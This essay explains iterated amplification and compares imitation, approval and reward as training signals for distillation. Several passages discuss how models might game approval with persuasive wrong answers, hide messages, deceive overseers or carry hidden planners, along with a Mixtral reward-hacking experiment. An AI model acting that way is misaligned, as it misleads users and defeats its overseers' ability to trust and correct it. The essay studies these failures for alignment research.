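# Imitation, approval and reinforcement learning as training signals for distillation in iterated amplification

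## How amplification and distillation work

Iterated amplification, also called iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), is a proposed method for training AI systems on tasks that people can neither carry out nor check unaided. Each round has two steps. In amplification, a person teams up with several copies of the current model, and the team answers questions better than one copy could. In distillation, a new model learns to do alone what the team did. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) set out the method and tried it on small problems.

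### Tasks that nobody can demonstrate or judge

Any training method needs a training signal, a measure of how well the model is doing. A program can supply it for tasks like winning at Go or sorting a list, and a person can supply it for labelling photographs by demonstrating the task or rating attempts at it. For more complex tasks, neither can. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), which announced the method, gives the examples of designing a transit system and managing the security of a large computer network. Nobody can tell that a transit plan is the right one just by looking at it, and waiting to see how the city fares would mean a ten-year delay for each new data point, as Christiano and colleagues point out.

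Developers in this position tend to use a proxy, something easy to measure that usually goes along with what they want. For example, they might measure user satisfaction in place of long-term benefit to society. Christiano and colleagues warn that when reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) optimizes strongly for the proxy, the model may keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings.

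Amplification is meant to avoid the need for the proxy. The assumption is that a person who cannot do the whole task can still break it into smaller pieces and do the smallest ones directly. For example, most administrators can say whether one line in a log file looks suspicious, even though nobody can secure a whole network in one sitting.

### The loop, followed through a contract

The person is the overseer, H, and the current model is X. Amplify(H, X), the amplified overseer, is H working with several copies of X. H receives a question, asks a copy of X a subquestion, reads the answer, and then asks the next subquestion. After a fixed number of subquestions, H writes a final answer.

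In an invented example, H is asked whether a sixty-page supply contract allows the supplier to raise its price, but has no time to read the whole contract. So far, X can do only small tasks that it learned by copying H. It can say whether a single page deals with price changes, and it can restate a single clause in plain words.

In round one, H splits the question into finding the clause and reading it. H gives each page to a copy of X, and the copy with page 31 identifies clause 14. H then passes clause 14 to one more copy, which reports that the supplier may raise the price once a year on ninety days' notice, "subject to Schedule 3". These sixty-one calls use up H's budget, so H answers that the supplier may raise the price once a year with ninety days' notice, subject to whatever Schedule 3 contains. The question and answer go into a training set with thousands of similar pairs from other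 contracts, and a new model, X₁, learns to answer questions about a contract in a single call. The training set also has to cover likely subquestions, such as "which clause deals with price?" and "what does this schedule say?", because X₁ will answer those in the next round.

In round two, H splits the question the same way, but each half can now be a bigger job. One copy of X₁ takes the whole contract and finds clause 14 in one call. Another reads the clause. H has plenty of budget left and asks a third copy what Schedule 3 says about price rises. The schedule caps them at inflation and rules them out for the first two years. H now answers that prices can rise once a year from the third year, by up to inflation, with ninety days' notice. The next model, X₂, learns to give this fuller answer directly.

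At first X answers at random, so H ignores it and the first model learns only from H. After that, the team only has to do somewhat better than its members do alone. Christiano and colleagues argue that X can still learn from the team if ten copies together do 10% better than one. Because a person's time is expensive, their implementation also trains a second model to imitate how H chooses subquestions and combines answers, and that model generates most of the training data.

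The only measure of a good answer in this loop is H's judgment. When choosing the subquestions and combining the replies, H decides matters such as whether the answer should mention the notice period and how much doubt about Schedule 3 is tolerable. X therefore has to learn H's standards as well as H's skill.

All of this assumes that coordinated copies outperform a single copy, and there is now good evidence that they can on long documents. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) let a model write code that splits a long text and calls a model on the pieces. On a test where the answer depends on nearly every pair of entries in a long list, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.1 out of 100 alone, 58 with one level of such calls and 76 with three. This supports the claim that questions about long texts can be broken into manageable pieces. But the model did the splitting itself,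 with no person on the team, so the result is not evidence about whether the process preserves a person's standards.

### Why distil the team

Without distillation, the number of calls needed to answer a question grows exponentially with the depth of the tree. Zhang and colleagues use roughly this kind of undistilled team at a cost comparable to ordinary use of the model, but their trees are at most three levels deep and a cheaper model answers GPT-5's sub-calls. Iterated amplification needs many more levels. A reader's comment under the explainer *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* works through the smallest interesting case, in which H consults two copies in every round and the model after n rounds stands in for 2ⁿ − 1 people. That makes 1,023 people after ten rounds and more than a million after twenty, and without distillation every question would need all of them. With distillation,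 each round needs one overseer and a limited number of calls, however many rounds came before.

Distillation will usually lose some of the amplified system's ability. Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller (2019), in *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, give the example of 384 × 19, which splits into 300 × 19 and 84 × 19, and then into smaller products, down to single digits. A model that can multiply single digits can do the whole multiplication by splitting it this way, but a small neural network cannot learn to multiply large numbers in one call, even from correct answers. They note that, in general, one call cannot reproduce an exponentially large tree of calls. What distillation loses depends in part on the training signal.

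Distillation can still preserve much of the amplified system's ability. In *AgentArk*, Luo, Jin and colleagues (2026) had five copies of a language model debate problems, mostly in mathematics, and then trained single models on the debates. The single models improved by 4.8% on average and ended slightly below the debating team. This setting was easier than the one amplification is meant for, because the experimenters knew the correct answers and kept only the reasoning that reached them.

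### HCH, the limit of the loop

Suppose distillation were perfect. X₁ would then answer exactly as H would with one layer of helpers, X₂ as H would with two, and so on. Continue forever and the result is an unlimited tree of humans, each of whom can put questions to further copies of the same tree. Paul Christiano named it HCH, for "humans consulting HCH". As an equation:

HCH = Amplify(H, HCH)

Giving H access to HCH produces HCH, so another round of amplification changes nothing. AlphaGo Zero, the Go program, has a similar stopping point. Its network suggests moves, a search calls the network many times to find better ones, and the network then learns to predict the search's choices. Training is complete when searching no longer changes the network's suggestions. HCH depends on the humans in the tree to judge which answers are better, because it has no equivalent of Go's score.

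Nobody can build HCH, because reaching it would take unlimited data, an unlimited model and unlimited training time (Hubinger, 2020, *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*). Hubinger adds that the loop approaches HCH only when the model learns by imitation. If the model learns to win the team's approval instead, the loop generally approaches a different tree, in which approval-seeking models sit between the humans.

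### Probabilities, divergence and reward

A language model does not hold one fixed answer to a question. It assigns a probability to every possible answer, and it does so piece by piece. If an answer y consists of the tokens (words or parts of words) y₁, y₂, … , then the model π gives it the probability

π(y | q) = π(y₁ | q) × π(y₂ | q, y₁) × π(y₃ | q, y₁, y₂) × …

where q is the question, here with the contract attached. The simplest way to train such a model on the team's answers is to make those answers as probable as possible. Log-likelihood training adjusts the model to maximise

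Σᵢ log π(yᵢ | qᵢ)

over all the recorded pairs of question qᵢ and team answer yᵢ. The logarithm turns products into sums and punishes the model severely for giving a recorded answer a probability near zero.

The team does not always give the same answer either, so it too has a distribution, P. KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler) measures how far one distribution is from another:

KL(P ‖ π) = Σ P(y | q) × log [ P(y | q) / π(y | q) ], summed over all answers y

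The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. Swapping P and π gives a different number. The forward KL, KL(P ‖ π), puts the team first. It weights each answer by how often the team gives it, so the penalty becomes very large if the model almost never gives an answer that the team does give. The reverse KL, KL(π ‖ P), puts the model first, and its penalty becomes very large if the model gives answers that the team almost never would.

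Song and Zheng (2026) explain in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* that the average negative log-likelihood of the team's answers equals the forward KL plus a term that depends only on the team. Maximising likelihood on enough data therefore minimises the forward KL.

A small calculation shows how much the direction can matter. Suppose the team gives two acceptable answers to the contract question equally often and a wrong one 2% of the time. Suppose also that the new model is too limited to match these frequencies and training can produce only the two versions below.

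| | Team | Spread-out model | Narrow model |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, once a year" | 49% | 30% | 96% |
| "Yes, on ninety days' notice" | 49% | 30% | 2% |
| "No, never" | 2% | 40% | 2% |
| Forward KL (team first) | | 0.42 | 1.24 |
| Reverse KL (model first) | | 0.90 | 0.58 |

The forward KL favours the spread-out model, which covers both acceptable answers but is wrong 40% of the time. The reverse KL favours the narrow model, which is rarely wrong but has nearly stopped giving one of the two acceptable answers. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) uses the standard names for these tendencies, "mode-covering" and "mode-seeking" respectively. If the model could match the team exactly, both divergences would be zero and the choice between them would not affect the ideal result.

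Reinforcement learning needs a few more terms. A policy is a rule that gives, for each situation s, the probability of each action a, written π(a | s). A language model is already a policy: the situation is the text so far and the action is what it writes next. A reward, r(s, a), is a number that scores an action in a situation. The return is the sum of the rewards over a whole task, and since both the policy and the world involve chance, training aims at its average, the expected return:

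J(π) = E[ r(s₁, a₁) + r(s₂, a₂) + … + r(s_T, a_T) ]

Here T is the number of steps, and E is the average over everything that might happen when π chooses the actions. If T is 1, only the immediate reward counts, but when T is larger, an action with a low immediate reward can be worth taking because it leads to higher rewards later.

### Three candidate signals

The amplified overseer can supply any of these signals. Under the imitation objective, the model learns to produce the outputs the amplified overseer would produce. Under the approval objective, the amplified overseer rates each output individually and the model learns to maximise that rating. Under the episode-reward objective, the amplified overseer gives rewards throughout a multi-step task (find the clause, write to the supplier, deal with the reply), and reinforcement learning trains the model to maximise their sum.

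Christiano and colleagues left the choice of training signal open. In their experiments, on five toy problems with a hand-written program in place of the human, they used supervised learning to train X to predict the team's answers. They listed this as a simplification and suspected that many important applications would instead involve learning a reward function from the amplified overseer and training X to maximise it. They did not specify whether that reward should cover one answer or a long series of actions. Evans and colleagues also describe distillation by supervised learning and say that reinforcement learning could replace it.

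The commenter who counted the 2ⁿ − 1 people thought the scheme was safe when the new model imitates the team but unsafe when it optimises a reward from the team, and asked for the two designs to have different names.

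## Imitating the amplified overseer

Under the imitation objective, training brings the model's distribution of answers, π, as close as possible to the team's, P. It minimises

L(π) = E_q [ D(P(· | q), π(· | q)) ]

where D measures how far apart the two distributions are and E_q averages over the training questions. Developers have two main choices for D. The model can learn to predict recorded answers, or it can learn to fool a second model that tries to tell its answers from the team's.

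### Predicting answers or fooling a discriminator

Prediction is ordinary log-likelihood training. In round two of the contract example, the team answered that prices can rise once a year from the third year. Suppose X₂, partway through training, has to continue "once a year from the" and gives non-negligible probability to only three continuations.

| Next word | Before | Push on its score | After |
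|---|---|---|---|
| "first" | 70% | −0.70 | 39% |
| "third" (recorded) | 20% | +0.80 | 50% |
| "second" | 10% | −0.10 | 10% |

X₂ holds a raw score for each word, and turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. The push is the direction that raises the log-probability of the recorded word fastest. It equals one minus the current probability for the recorded word, and minus the current probability for any other word. Adding the pushes to the scores once gives the last column, and the penalty, −log π, falls from 1.61 to 0.69. A real network follows the same principle, but takes much smaller steps and shares its weights between all words.

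H finished the answer before this update began, and nobody rates what X₂ would have written. The update also doesn't depend on how bad each mistake is. It pushes "first" down more than "second" only because X₂ gave "first" more probability, and it would do the same if "first" were a harmless mistake and "second" a disastrous one.

In the other method, a discriminator takes a question and an answer and estimates the probability that the answer came from the team. It trains on answers from both the team and the model, while the model trains to produce answers that the discriminator misclassifies. For any given model, the best discriminator outputs P / (P + π). This equals one half for every answer only when π equals P, so the ideal result of both methods is a perfect copy of the team.

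Arbital's *Safe training procedures for human-imitators*, an entry on a website of alignment explainers, describes how the methods fail differently. A discriminator makes some failures obvious. If the person always solves Sudoku puzzles and the model cannot, the discriminator only has to check the grid. It could also catch an answer that cites clause 61 of a contract with forty clauses. A log-likelihood score doesn't make such failures obvious, because nobody knows how well a perfect model would score.

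A discriminator cannot penalise differences it cannot detect. Arbital's example is a model that imitates a person's photos of cat drawings but hides messages in them. Training the model to predict the person's photos does penalise this, because if the model assigned half its probability to photos with messages, each photo the person really took would become half as probable.

Prediction requires assigning probabilities to answers, which can be computationally harder than producing them. Suppose H multiplies two large primes and writes down only the product. A model can easily do the same, but to give H's answers the right probability, it has to recognise which numbers are products of two primes, which is much harder than multiplying.

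### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues used prediction in their experiments. Each of their five tasks has a set of facts, such as the connections in a graph, and questions about them. X sees all the facts. H, here a hand-written program, sees only the question, but can ask X subquestions and look up individual facts.

| Task | Question | How H splits it | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|---|
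| Permutation powering | Where does an item end up after up to 63 applications of a reshuffling of 64 items? | Apply half the steps, then the other half | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of one variable in a chain of 64 definitions? | Evaluate the two variables it depends on, then look up the result | 6,000 |
| Union find | What label belongs to the tree containing a given point, in a forest of 64 points? | Find a point on the way to the label, then ask about that point | 20,000 |
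| Shortest path | How far is one point from another in a network of 64 points and 128 one-way links? | Find the first point on the path, then ask the distance from there | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do the values of a function add up to over all inputs matching a pattern such as 0\*\*1\*\*? | Fill the first gap with 0, then with 1, and add the results | 10,000 |

In the first task, H might be asked where item 5 ends up after 40 reshuffles. H asks X where item 5 is after 20. If X answers "item 31", H asks where item 31 is after another 20 and returns the answer. X cannot do 20 reshuffles at first, so it has to learn to handle 2 and 3 reshuffles before it can learn 4 to 7, and so on.

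The experiment has two layers of imitation. A model called H′ learns to imitate H from transcripts of H's decisions, and X learns to predict the answers of Amplify(H′, X). Training starts with problems of size 8 and moves to larger ones, up to 64, whenever X predicts at least 85% of these answers correctly. To keep the training target stable, Amplify(H′, X) uses an average of X's recent versions instead of the latest one.

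Christiano and colleagues compared this with supervised learning, in which X trains directly on correct answers. Amplification solved all five tasks and was at most modestly slower than supervised learning. The supervised learner needed tens of millions of correct answers, whereas amplification needed the 6,000 to 24,000 calls to H in the table, because splitting a problem is much easier to learn than solving it. Amplification took about twice the computation per question, because producing a team answer takes roughly as much computation as training on it. Each answer requires between three and ten calls to both X and H′, and X trains on it about ten times.

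X was always slightly less accurate than the team it was copying. The team was slightly less accurate on problems at each depth than X was on problems one level shallower, because it needed several of X's answers to be right at once. These losses stayed small in the experiments, which is encouraging for a method that repeats the copying many times.

Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show whether people can split up interesting real tasks, or whether a model could learn the messier ways in which people would do it. They chose tasks that a program can solve so that they could check the answers, and they started with a set of questions that already covered every subquestion. For real tasks, the designers would have to construct that set. The experiments also don't help much with the choice between training signals, because each question has one short correct answer,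 and a competent overseer would have given that answer the highest approval and reward too.

### Why perfect imitation might be safe

The best-known argument for imitation concerns models that imitate perfectly. Hubinger defines outer alignment as the question of whether we would like a model that really was trying to optimise the training objective, and inner alignment as the question of whether training will produce such a model. A stricter version of outer alignment considers only M\*, the set of all models that achieve the lowest possible loss. The loss is outer aligned at optimum if every model in M\* is trying to do what we want, even if it makes honest mistakes.

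Outer alignment at optimum is worth having even though no real model reaches the optimum. Unlike a proxy such as user satisfaction, a loss with this property does not lead to bad behavior when a strong model optimizes it to the extreme, although a model could still behave badly before reaching that point.

Hubinger's case that the imitation loss has this property comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

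1. The perfect minimiser of the imitation loss is HCH, the unlimited tree of humans.
2. HCH consists only of humans.
3. Carefully instructed humans are trying to do what we want.
4. Therefore the imitation loss is outer aligned at optimum.

The first premise overlooks other models with the same loss. A model could give exactly HCH's answers but break into the computer's operating system before each one. The loss compares only answers, so this model also scores perfectly, though it is clearly not trying to do what we want. On this reading, no loss that depends only on answers could be outer aligned at optimum. *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum*, a later post on the same definition, notes that the definition covers only a model's input-output behaviour. One can therefore rescue the premise by counting every channel through which the model affects the world as output, since the break-in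 is then an output that HCH would not have produced. This works in theory, but a training set of questions and answers measures only the answers, so developers would have to close the other channels some other way, for example by isolating the computer.

Groups of people often do things that no member would have chosen, and HCH, which consists of humans, could do the same. Yudkowsky (2018), in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, makes this objection using the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which a person who knows no Chinese produces fluent Chinese replies by following written rules. The whole system does not share the person's ignorance of Chinese. Yudkowsky argues that it need not share the person's good intentions either, since people can apply their values only to what they understand.

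Yudkowsky considers a large team of helpers who each work for one day, starting with arithmetic and reaching algebra by the evening. He doubts that such a team could invent an advanced, calculus-based method for training neural networks, unless the helpers blindly carried out the steps of a program that did the real thinking. In that case, their good intentions would not control the result.

Christiano, replying in the same text, doesn't claim that good parts always make a good whole. Christiano thinks systems go wrong because of particular optimisation pressures, so the plan is to start with agents that contain no harmful optimisation, combine them without adding any, and repeat. Christiano agrees that well-meaning agents could still carry out harmful optimisation together. They still disagree about how much thinking people can split into parts that someone understands, which Christiano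 wants to settle by experiment. Hubinger hopes to control what the humans in the tree do, so that all the optimisation comes from them and none from, say, ideas that spread through the tree because they are good at spreading.

That control would have to come from the instructions in the third premise. They might forbid running programs that nobody in the tree understands, or searching through many candidate answers for the most convincing one. Each such rule removes a danger but probably some ability too. At the extreme, a tree of people who answer only simple arithmetic questions would be perfectly aligned but useless. The claim that HCH is aligned therefore means little without a description of what HCH can do.

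A natural reply is that this is a worry about competitiveness, and that careful instructions are more likely to make the tree too weak than hostile. Hubinger assesses competitiveness separately, and considers a safe proposal that achieves nothing unacceptable. Hubinger also accepts that a tree of humans may be unable to reproduce flashes of insight, in which case imitation would fail at tasks that need them. The reply seems right but incomplete, because the argument needs a single set of instructions that makes the tree both safe and useful, and nobody has written one yet.

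### When the copy is slightly wrong

Yudkowsky accepts that an exact imitation of a human would have the same alignment as that human, and calls this the most interesting idea in the proposal. He thinks that how quickly this guarantee disappears as the copy becomes less exact depends on the kind of error. A copy of Christiano whose only difference was being five IQ points less clever would probably be fine, but a copy that people merely cannot tell from Christiano could have any harmful property that people cannot detect. For example, a program that it wrote to solve Rubik's cubes might also use the computer's memory chips to transmit phone signals.

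Christiano replies that perfect imitation is implausible and that the proposal does not rely on it. The proposal relies instead on a smarter overseer that can see some of the model's internal reasoning, and on separate methods for finding the situations where a model would behave worst.

Log-likelihood training is poor at removing rare errors. If a model matches the team perfectly except that it replaces one answer in a million with a harmful one, each recorded answer loses a millionth of its probability, and the average penalty rises by 0.000001. Yudkowsky calculated that comparing such a model's predictions with a million real human answers would give odds of only about 2.7 to 1 against it. Reaching 1,000 to 1 would take seven million answers, and in his scenario each answer takes a person a day. Christiano thinks a cleverer method could expose each bad model with a small, fixed number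 of samples, but he did not give one.

Training a model to predict the team makes only the forward KL divergence small, but ruling out acts that the team would never take requires a small reverse KL. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that the forward KL can be arbitrarily close to zero while the reverse KL is infinite. If the team never emails the contract to a competitor and the model does so once in 10,000 answers, the forward KL is 0.0001 and the reverse KL is infinite. Over 10,000 answers, the model has a 63% chance of sending at least one such email.

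A well-trained imitator may still assign some probability to such acts because, in an unfamiliar situation, it lacks the evidence to rule out everything the demonstrator would never do. Simple behaviours are especially hard to rule out, since a careful learner gives simple explanations more weight. An imitator will seldom perform these acts on its own, but the danger grows if developers then optimise it for a reward, because optimisation can select for them.

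Cohen and colleagues demonstrated this with Mixtral, an open language model. Mixtral wrote both sides of a chat between a teacher and a student, and reinforcement learning trained the teacher's side to make the student's replies more positive. A limit on the reverse KL kept the trained teacher close to the original Mixtral over the whole chat. The teacher drifted towards saying nothing, because the student then tended to say nothing back and the scoring program gave an empty reply a neutral 0.5 out of 1.

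The tighter of Cohen and colleagues' two limits roughly allows the teacher to adopt a behaviour that Mixtral would show in one chat out of 22,000. They doubt that even one in 22,000 of the conversations Mixtral was trained on had a teacher who repeatedly responded to a student with silence. So the optimised model was close to Mixtral but probably much further from the people Mixtral imitated. The harm was trivial, and the result concerns imitation followed by reinforcement learning, not imitation alone.

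*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) offers a theoretical remedy for the imitator itself, which defers to the demonstrator when it is uncertain. The imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. If three models give an action probabilities of 11%, 22% and 44%, the imitator takes it 11% of the time. The imitator's probabilities for all actions then add up to less than one, and it lets the demonstrator decide the rest of the time.

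In a toy simulation, an imitator of this kind recommended restaurants to a travel agency's fussy clients. It asked for help about 487 times in 32,768 steps, and no client left in any of 20 runs. If the true model of the demonstrator is in the plausible set and assigns an action zero probability, the imitator never takes that action on its own.

The proven guarantee is weak for acts that are merely very unlikely. Even with generous values (two possible actions, a hundred steps, an initial probability of 10% on the true model, and a threshold of 0.01 for treating a model as plausible), the formula limits the imitator's chance of a bad event only if the demonstrator's own chance is below 10⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰. The method also assumes that the true model is among those the imitator considers, and nobody yet knows how to approximate the method for a large language model.

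### Could an imitator of humans be catastrophic?

The theorems leave open whether a real imitator would do something disastrous. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (*AI Magazine*, 2025), Cohen and Hutter argue that an advanced imitator of humans would very probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept extinction if they had that control. An imitator that gained total control and accepted extinction would be easy to tell from a person. But training pushes the model towards being indistinguishable from a person, so anyone who predicts catastrophe has to defend every step of the scenario they describe.

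They then reply to six such stories, including one from Krueger's *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019). People plan, so a flexible model that learns to copy their decisions should come to contain something like a planning process, though probably not exactly the right one. For example, the person might plan only a few steps ahead while the model learns to plan without that limit, and such a planner might seek resources and power that the person would never have sought. Krueger was unsure how serious this is, and thought that the errors might be harmless or that developers could restrict the model to prevent planning.

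Cohen and Hutter answer that even thorough human work, such as revising a paper for hours, looks nothing like taking over the world to make sure of a goal, so a model that learned unlimited planning would fit the data badly. It might fit if it planned without limit only in a few special contexts and acted like a person everywhere else, but training should prefer a simpler explanation of the data. This is a good answer where the data show people limiting how far they go to reach a goal. It is weaker in situations unlike any in the data, where both kinds of planner fit equally well and the model's behaviour depends on which one training favours.

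In another of the six stories, a model contains a planner with its own goal. The planner imitates well during training, so training leaves it alone, and it pursues its goal once people start using the model. Cohen and Hutter make two objections. First, the planner would need to represent itself as something that lasts beyond the next training update, and accurate prediction doesn't require this. Second, the planner's only useful function during training is to approve the output of whatever part does the imitating. A fixed "yes" would work equally well, so training should gradually remove the planner and reuse its weights. They admit that the second objection depends on the model's architecture, is harder to make when parts of the network share weights, and is not decisive.

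The opening argument has a gap too. A commenter named Matthew, replying to a forum post of Cohen and Hutter's paper, agrees with its conclusion but points out that nobody has ever been able to take total control, so history can't show what people would do if they could. Another reader answers that few people want vast power, and that those who gain it do so gradually. Matthew replies that well over one person in ten might take ten trillion dollars without others' consent if they could keep and spend it. Matthew thinks imitators are safe mainly because they will be about as weak as people.

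That matters a great deal for iterated amplification, which aims to produce systems much more capable than any person. After twenty rounds, the model is copying a team that stands in for more than a million people, and nothing in human history shows how such a team behaves. Cohen and Hutter's argument applies most directly to the first round, when the model learns from H alone. In later rounds the argument also depends on the premises about HCH, and each new team contains the previous model with any rare errors it has.

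Hubinger does not expect the imitation loss to deal with a hidden planner, so the amplified overseer also inspects the current model for deceptive or catastrophic behaviour whenever the target changes, using tools that reveal some of the model's internal workings. The overseer is always at least as strong as any team the model has learned from, but the model may become stronger than those teams if it finds a more efficient way to do what they do. Even a model weaker than the overseer might hide its deception, because deception could be easier to hide than to detect.

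## Maximising the overseer's approval, for one answer or a whole task

Imitation needs the amplified overseer to write good answers, while the other two objectives only need it to recognise them. Developers call this kind of training reinforcement learning. That name can mean an algorithm for raising a score when nobody can calculate how a small change to the model's weights would change the score. It can also mean the objective of maximising the sum of rewards over a task of many steps. Training for approval uses the algorithm but does not maximise that sum.

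William_S (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework*, asked what amplification would look like with reinforcement learning as the distillation step. In the comments, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah asked why anyone would want to use reinforcement learning there. It usually maximises a sum of rewards over time, and the hard part is working out which earlier actions deserve credit for a later reward. That problem doesn't arise if the team rates each answer as soon as it arrives. Christiano replied that the algorithm is still necessary because a model has to write its answer one word at a time, and that "RL" is just the normal name for it, though "contextual bandits" would do as well. In a contextual bandit problem, the learner sees a situation, makes one choice and receives one reward, and the choice doesn't affect the next situation.

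Shah then suggested how the two descriptions fit together. The situation is the question plus the answer so far, and each action adds a word. The action that ends the answer gets the team's rating as its reward, and every other action gets a reward of zero. Every word in the answer receives credit for that rating, but earlier answers never do. A step under the approval objective is therefore a whole answer, which can be pages long before anyone rates it.

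### Approval-directed agents

The approval objective goes back to Christiano's 2014 essay *Approval directed agents*, which proposed an alternative to giving AI systems goals. For each action it could take, an approval-directed agent estimates how highly H would rate that action after thinking about it at length. It takes the action with the highest expected rating:

a\* = the action a that maximises E[ R(s, a) ]

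where s is the situation and R(s, a) is H's rating. A chess program with the goal of winning looks for moves that win. An approval-directed one looks for moves that H thinks are good. An action has to look good to both the agent and H, so the weaker of the two limits the quality of the agent's decisions.

This limit is looser than it sounds, because the H in the formula can be far more capable than H normally is. The rating is hypothetical, so the agent can predict what H would conclude after hours of thought with powerful computers and many assistants, without anyone doing that thinking. H can also rate much smaller decisions, such as a chess program's choices about which lines of play to explore, instead of its final move. If H could think hard about each of billions of such choices, the program could become much smarter than H. An approval-directed agent can also help H oversee a stronger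 successor, and iterated amplification turns this idea into a training procedure.

Christiano argues that mistakes in setting up such an agent would do less harm than mistakes in specifying a goal. If H rated actions carelessly, the agent would do careless work and H would soon notice, unless H had also approved of hiding it. An agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the mistake so that nobody corrects it.

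The agent's choices depend on how H uses the rating scale. Christiano imagines an agent deciding whether to drive across a bridge that it thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, while H knows for certain whether the bridge is safe. If H rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, the agent expects a rating of 0.99 for crossing and 0.01 for going round, so it crosses. H could instead rate crossing highly only if the agent knows the bridge is safe, or make the ratings reflect how good each outcome is. For example, if a safe crossing earned 1, a detour 0.995 and a collapse 0, the agent would go round, because it would expect only 0.99 for crossing.

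In distillation the amplified overseer does the rating, and training maximises the average rating of the model's answers:

J(π) = E[ R(q, y) ], with q from the training questions and y from π(· | q)

A model that scores well on this objective is not necessarily an approval-directed agent. Christiano's agent predicts ratings as part of its decision procedure, whereas training only selects a model whose answers earned high ratings on the training questions. Christiano compares this with human evolution, which selected people for having children but did not make them reliably try to maximise reproduction. In 2014 he thought that a search treating the agent as a black box probably couldn't produce an approval-directed agent, but he later withdrew that conclusion.

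### How the team judges an answer

In the usual scheme, the model produces two answers to a question, and H decides which is better by asking copies of the model subquestions. Training then makes the model more likely to give the better answer. The same process applies to the copies' answers to the subquestions.

William_S asked how this loop would improve the ratings themselves. If H's ratings train a model to play an Atari game, the model will learn to play better, but H and the copies won't obviously get better at rating moves. William_S's answer is that rating a move involves questions of its own, such as which facts about the move's consequences would be most useful to H. The model can also learn to answer those questions for approval, so the next round's ratings are based on better information.

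Returning to the contract, suppose a customer asks when the supplier can raise its price, and the model might give any of three answers.

- **A** is what the team would have written: once a year from the third year, by up to inflation, with ninety days' notice.
- **B** adds something the team had missed. Clause 2 counts the years from the first delivery, which came eight months after signing, so the earliest possible rise is eight months later than it seemed.
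- **C** explains fluently that clause 9 freezes the price for the whole contract. In fact clause 9 covers only spare parts, but H doesn't check.

The team rates A 0.7, B 0.8 and C 0.9. The model currently gives A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%.

### The REINFORCE update

Nobody can differentiate H's rating with respect to the model's weights. REINFORCE, the standard algorithm for this situation, needs only the ratings themselves. The average rating is the sum of π(y) × R(y) over all answers, and its gradient (the direction in the weights that raises it fastest) is

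∇E[R] = Σ R(y) ∇π(y) = Σ π(y) R(y) ∇log π(y)

The last expression is an average over the model's own answers. Training can therefore estimate it by sampling an answer, asking the team for a rating, and moving the weights in the direction R(y) ∇log π(y). Subtracting a baseline b from every rating leaves the average unchanged, because the probabilities always add up to one, and it usually makes the estimate less noisy:

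∇E[R] = E[ (R(y) − b) ∇log π(y) ]

A natural baseline is the model's current average rating. For a word-by-word model, the baseline can be a prediction of the final rating from the words so far. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) returned to REINFORCE-style training for learning from human feedback, when proximal policy optimization, a more elaborate algorithm, was the standard choice in the literature.

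The term ∇log π(y) also appears in log-likelihood training, where it raises the probability of a recorded answer. REINFORCE applies it to an answer sampled from the model and multiplies it by the rating minus the baseline. If the rating is below the baseline, the multiplier is negative and the answer becomes less likely.

In the example the average rating is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.75.

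| Answer | Probability | Approval | Multiplier when sampled | Average push on its score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, the team's own answer | 0.6 | 0.7 | −0.05 | −0.030 |
| B, better but unexpected | 0.3 | 0.8 | +0.05 | +0.015 |
| C, persuasive and wrong | 0.1 | 0.9 | +0.15 | +0.015 |

The last column shows the average push, which is the probability times the multiplier if the model has one adjustable score per answer. C has the largest multiplier, three times B's, but the model gives C only a third as often as B, so their average pushes start out equal.

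They don't stay equal, because as B and C become more common, the average rating rises and B's advantage over it shrinks proportionally faster than C's. With small repeated updates, B climbs to about 51% of answers and then stalls. Once the average passes 0.8, training pushes B's score down as well, and C eventually takes over completely. A developer who stopped training when B peaked might conclude that approval training had found the best answer.

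Imitation would settle on A. It never finds B and gets rid of C, because the team would not have written B or C.

### Comparing answers and limiting the change

People often find it hard to say whether an answer deserves 0.7 or 0.8. In *Optimizing with comparisons*, Christiano suggests asking which of two answers is better, and by how much. Let C(y, y′) be a number from −1 to 1 that is positive when y is better, with C(y′, y) = −C(y, y′). During training, the current model generates two answers, y and y′, and is adjusted to increase C(y, y′) while treating y′ as fixed.

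If the comparison is the difference between two ratings, R(y) − R(y′), the opponent's rating acts as a baseline, so the average update is the same as before and C still wins. Comparisons can make H's judgments easier and less noisy, but they don't remove an error that H also makes when comparing.

Comparisons can express preferences that no rating scale can. Suppose H prefers a brief answer to a complete one, a complete one to a cautious one, and a cautious one to a brief one, so there is no top answer. Christiano treats the comparison as the payoff in a two-player zero-sum game. If training converges, it converges to the game's minimax equilibrium, a mixture of answers that no opponent can beat on average. If H's three preferences are equally strong, the model would give each answer a third of the time. No alternative reliably outperforms any answer in such a mixture, which Christiano thinks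 is enough for most uses.

Developers now often use a language model as the judge. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes training with a judge that reasons before it scores. The judge can rate one answer, compare two or assess a whole list, with or without a reference answer. This is the approval objective without H on the team, plus a penalty for moving away from a reference model π₀:

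maximise E[ R(q, y) ] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

The larger β is, the closer the trained model stays to π₀. For a single question, the best possible model gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y) × exp(R(y)/β). The results below use the example's model before approval training as π₀.

| Penalty strength β | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 31% | 12% |
| 0.1 | 28% | 38% | 34% |
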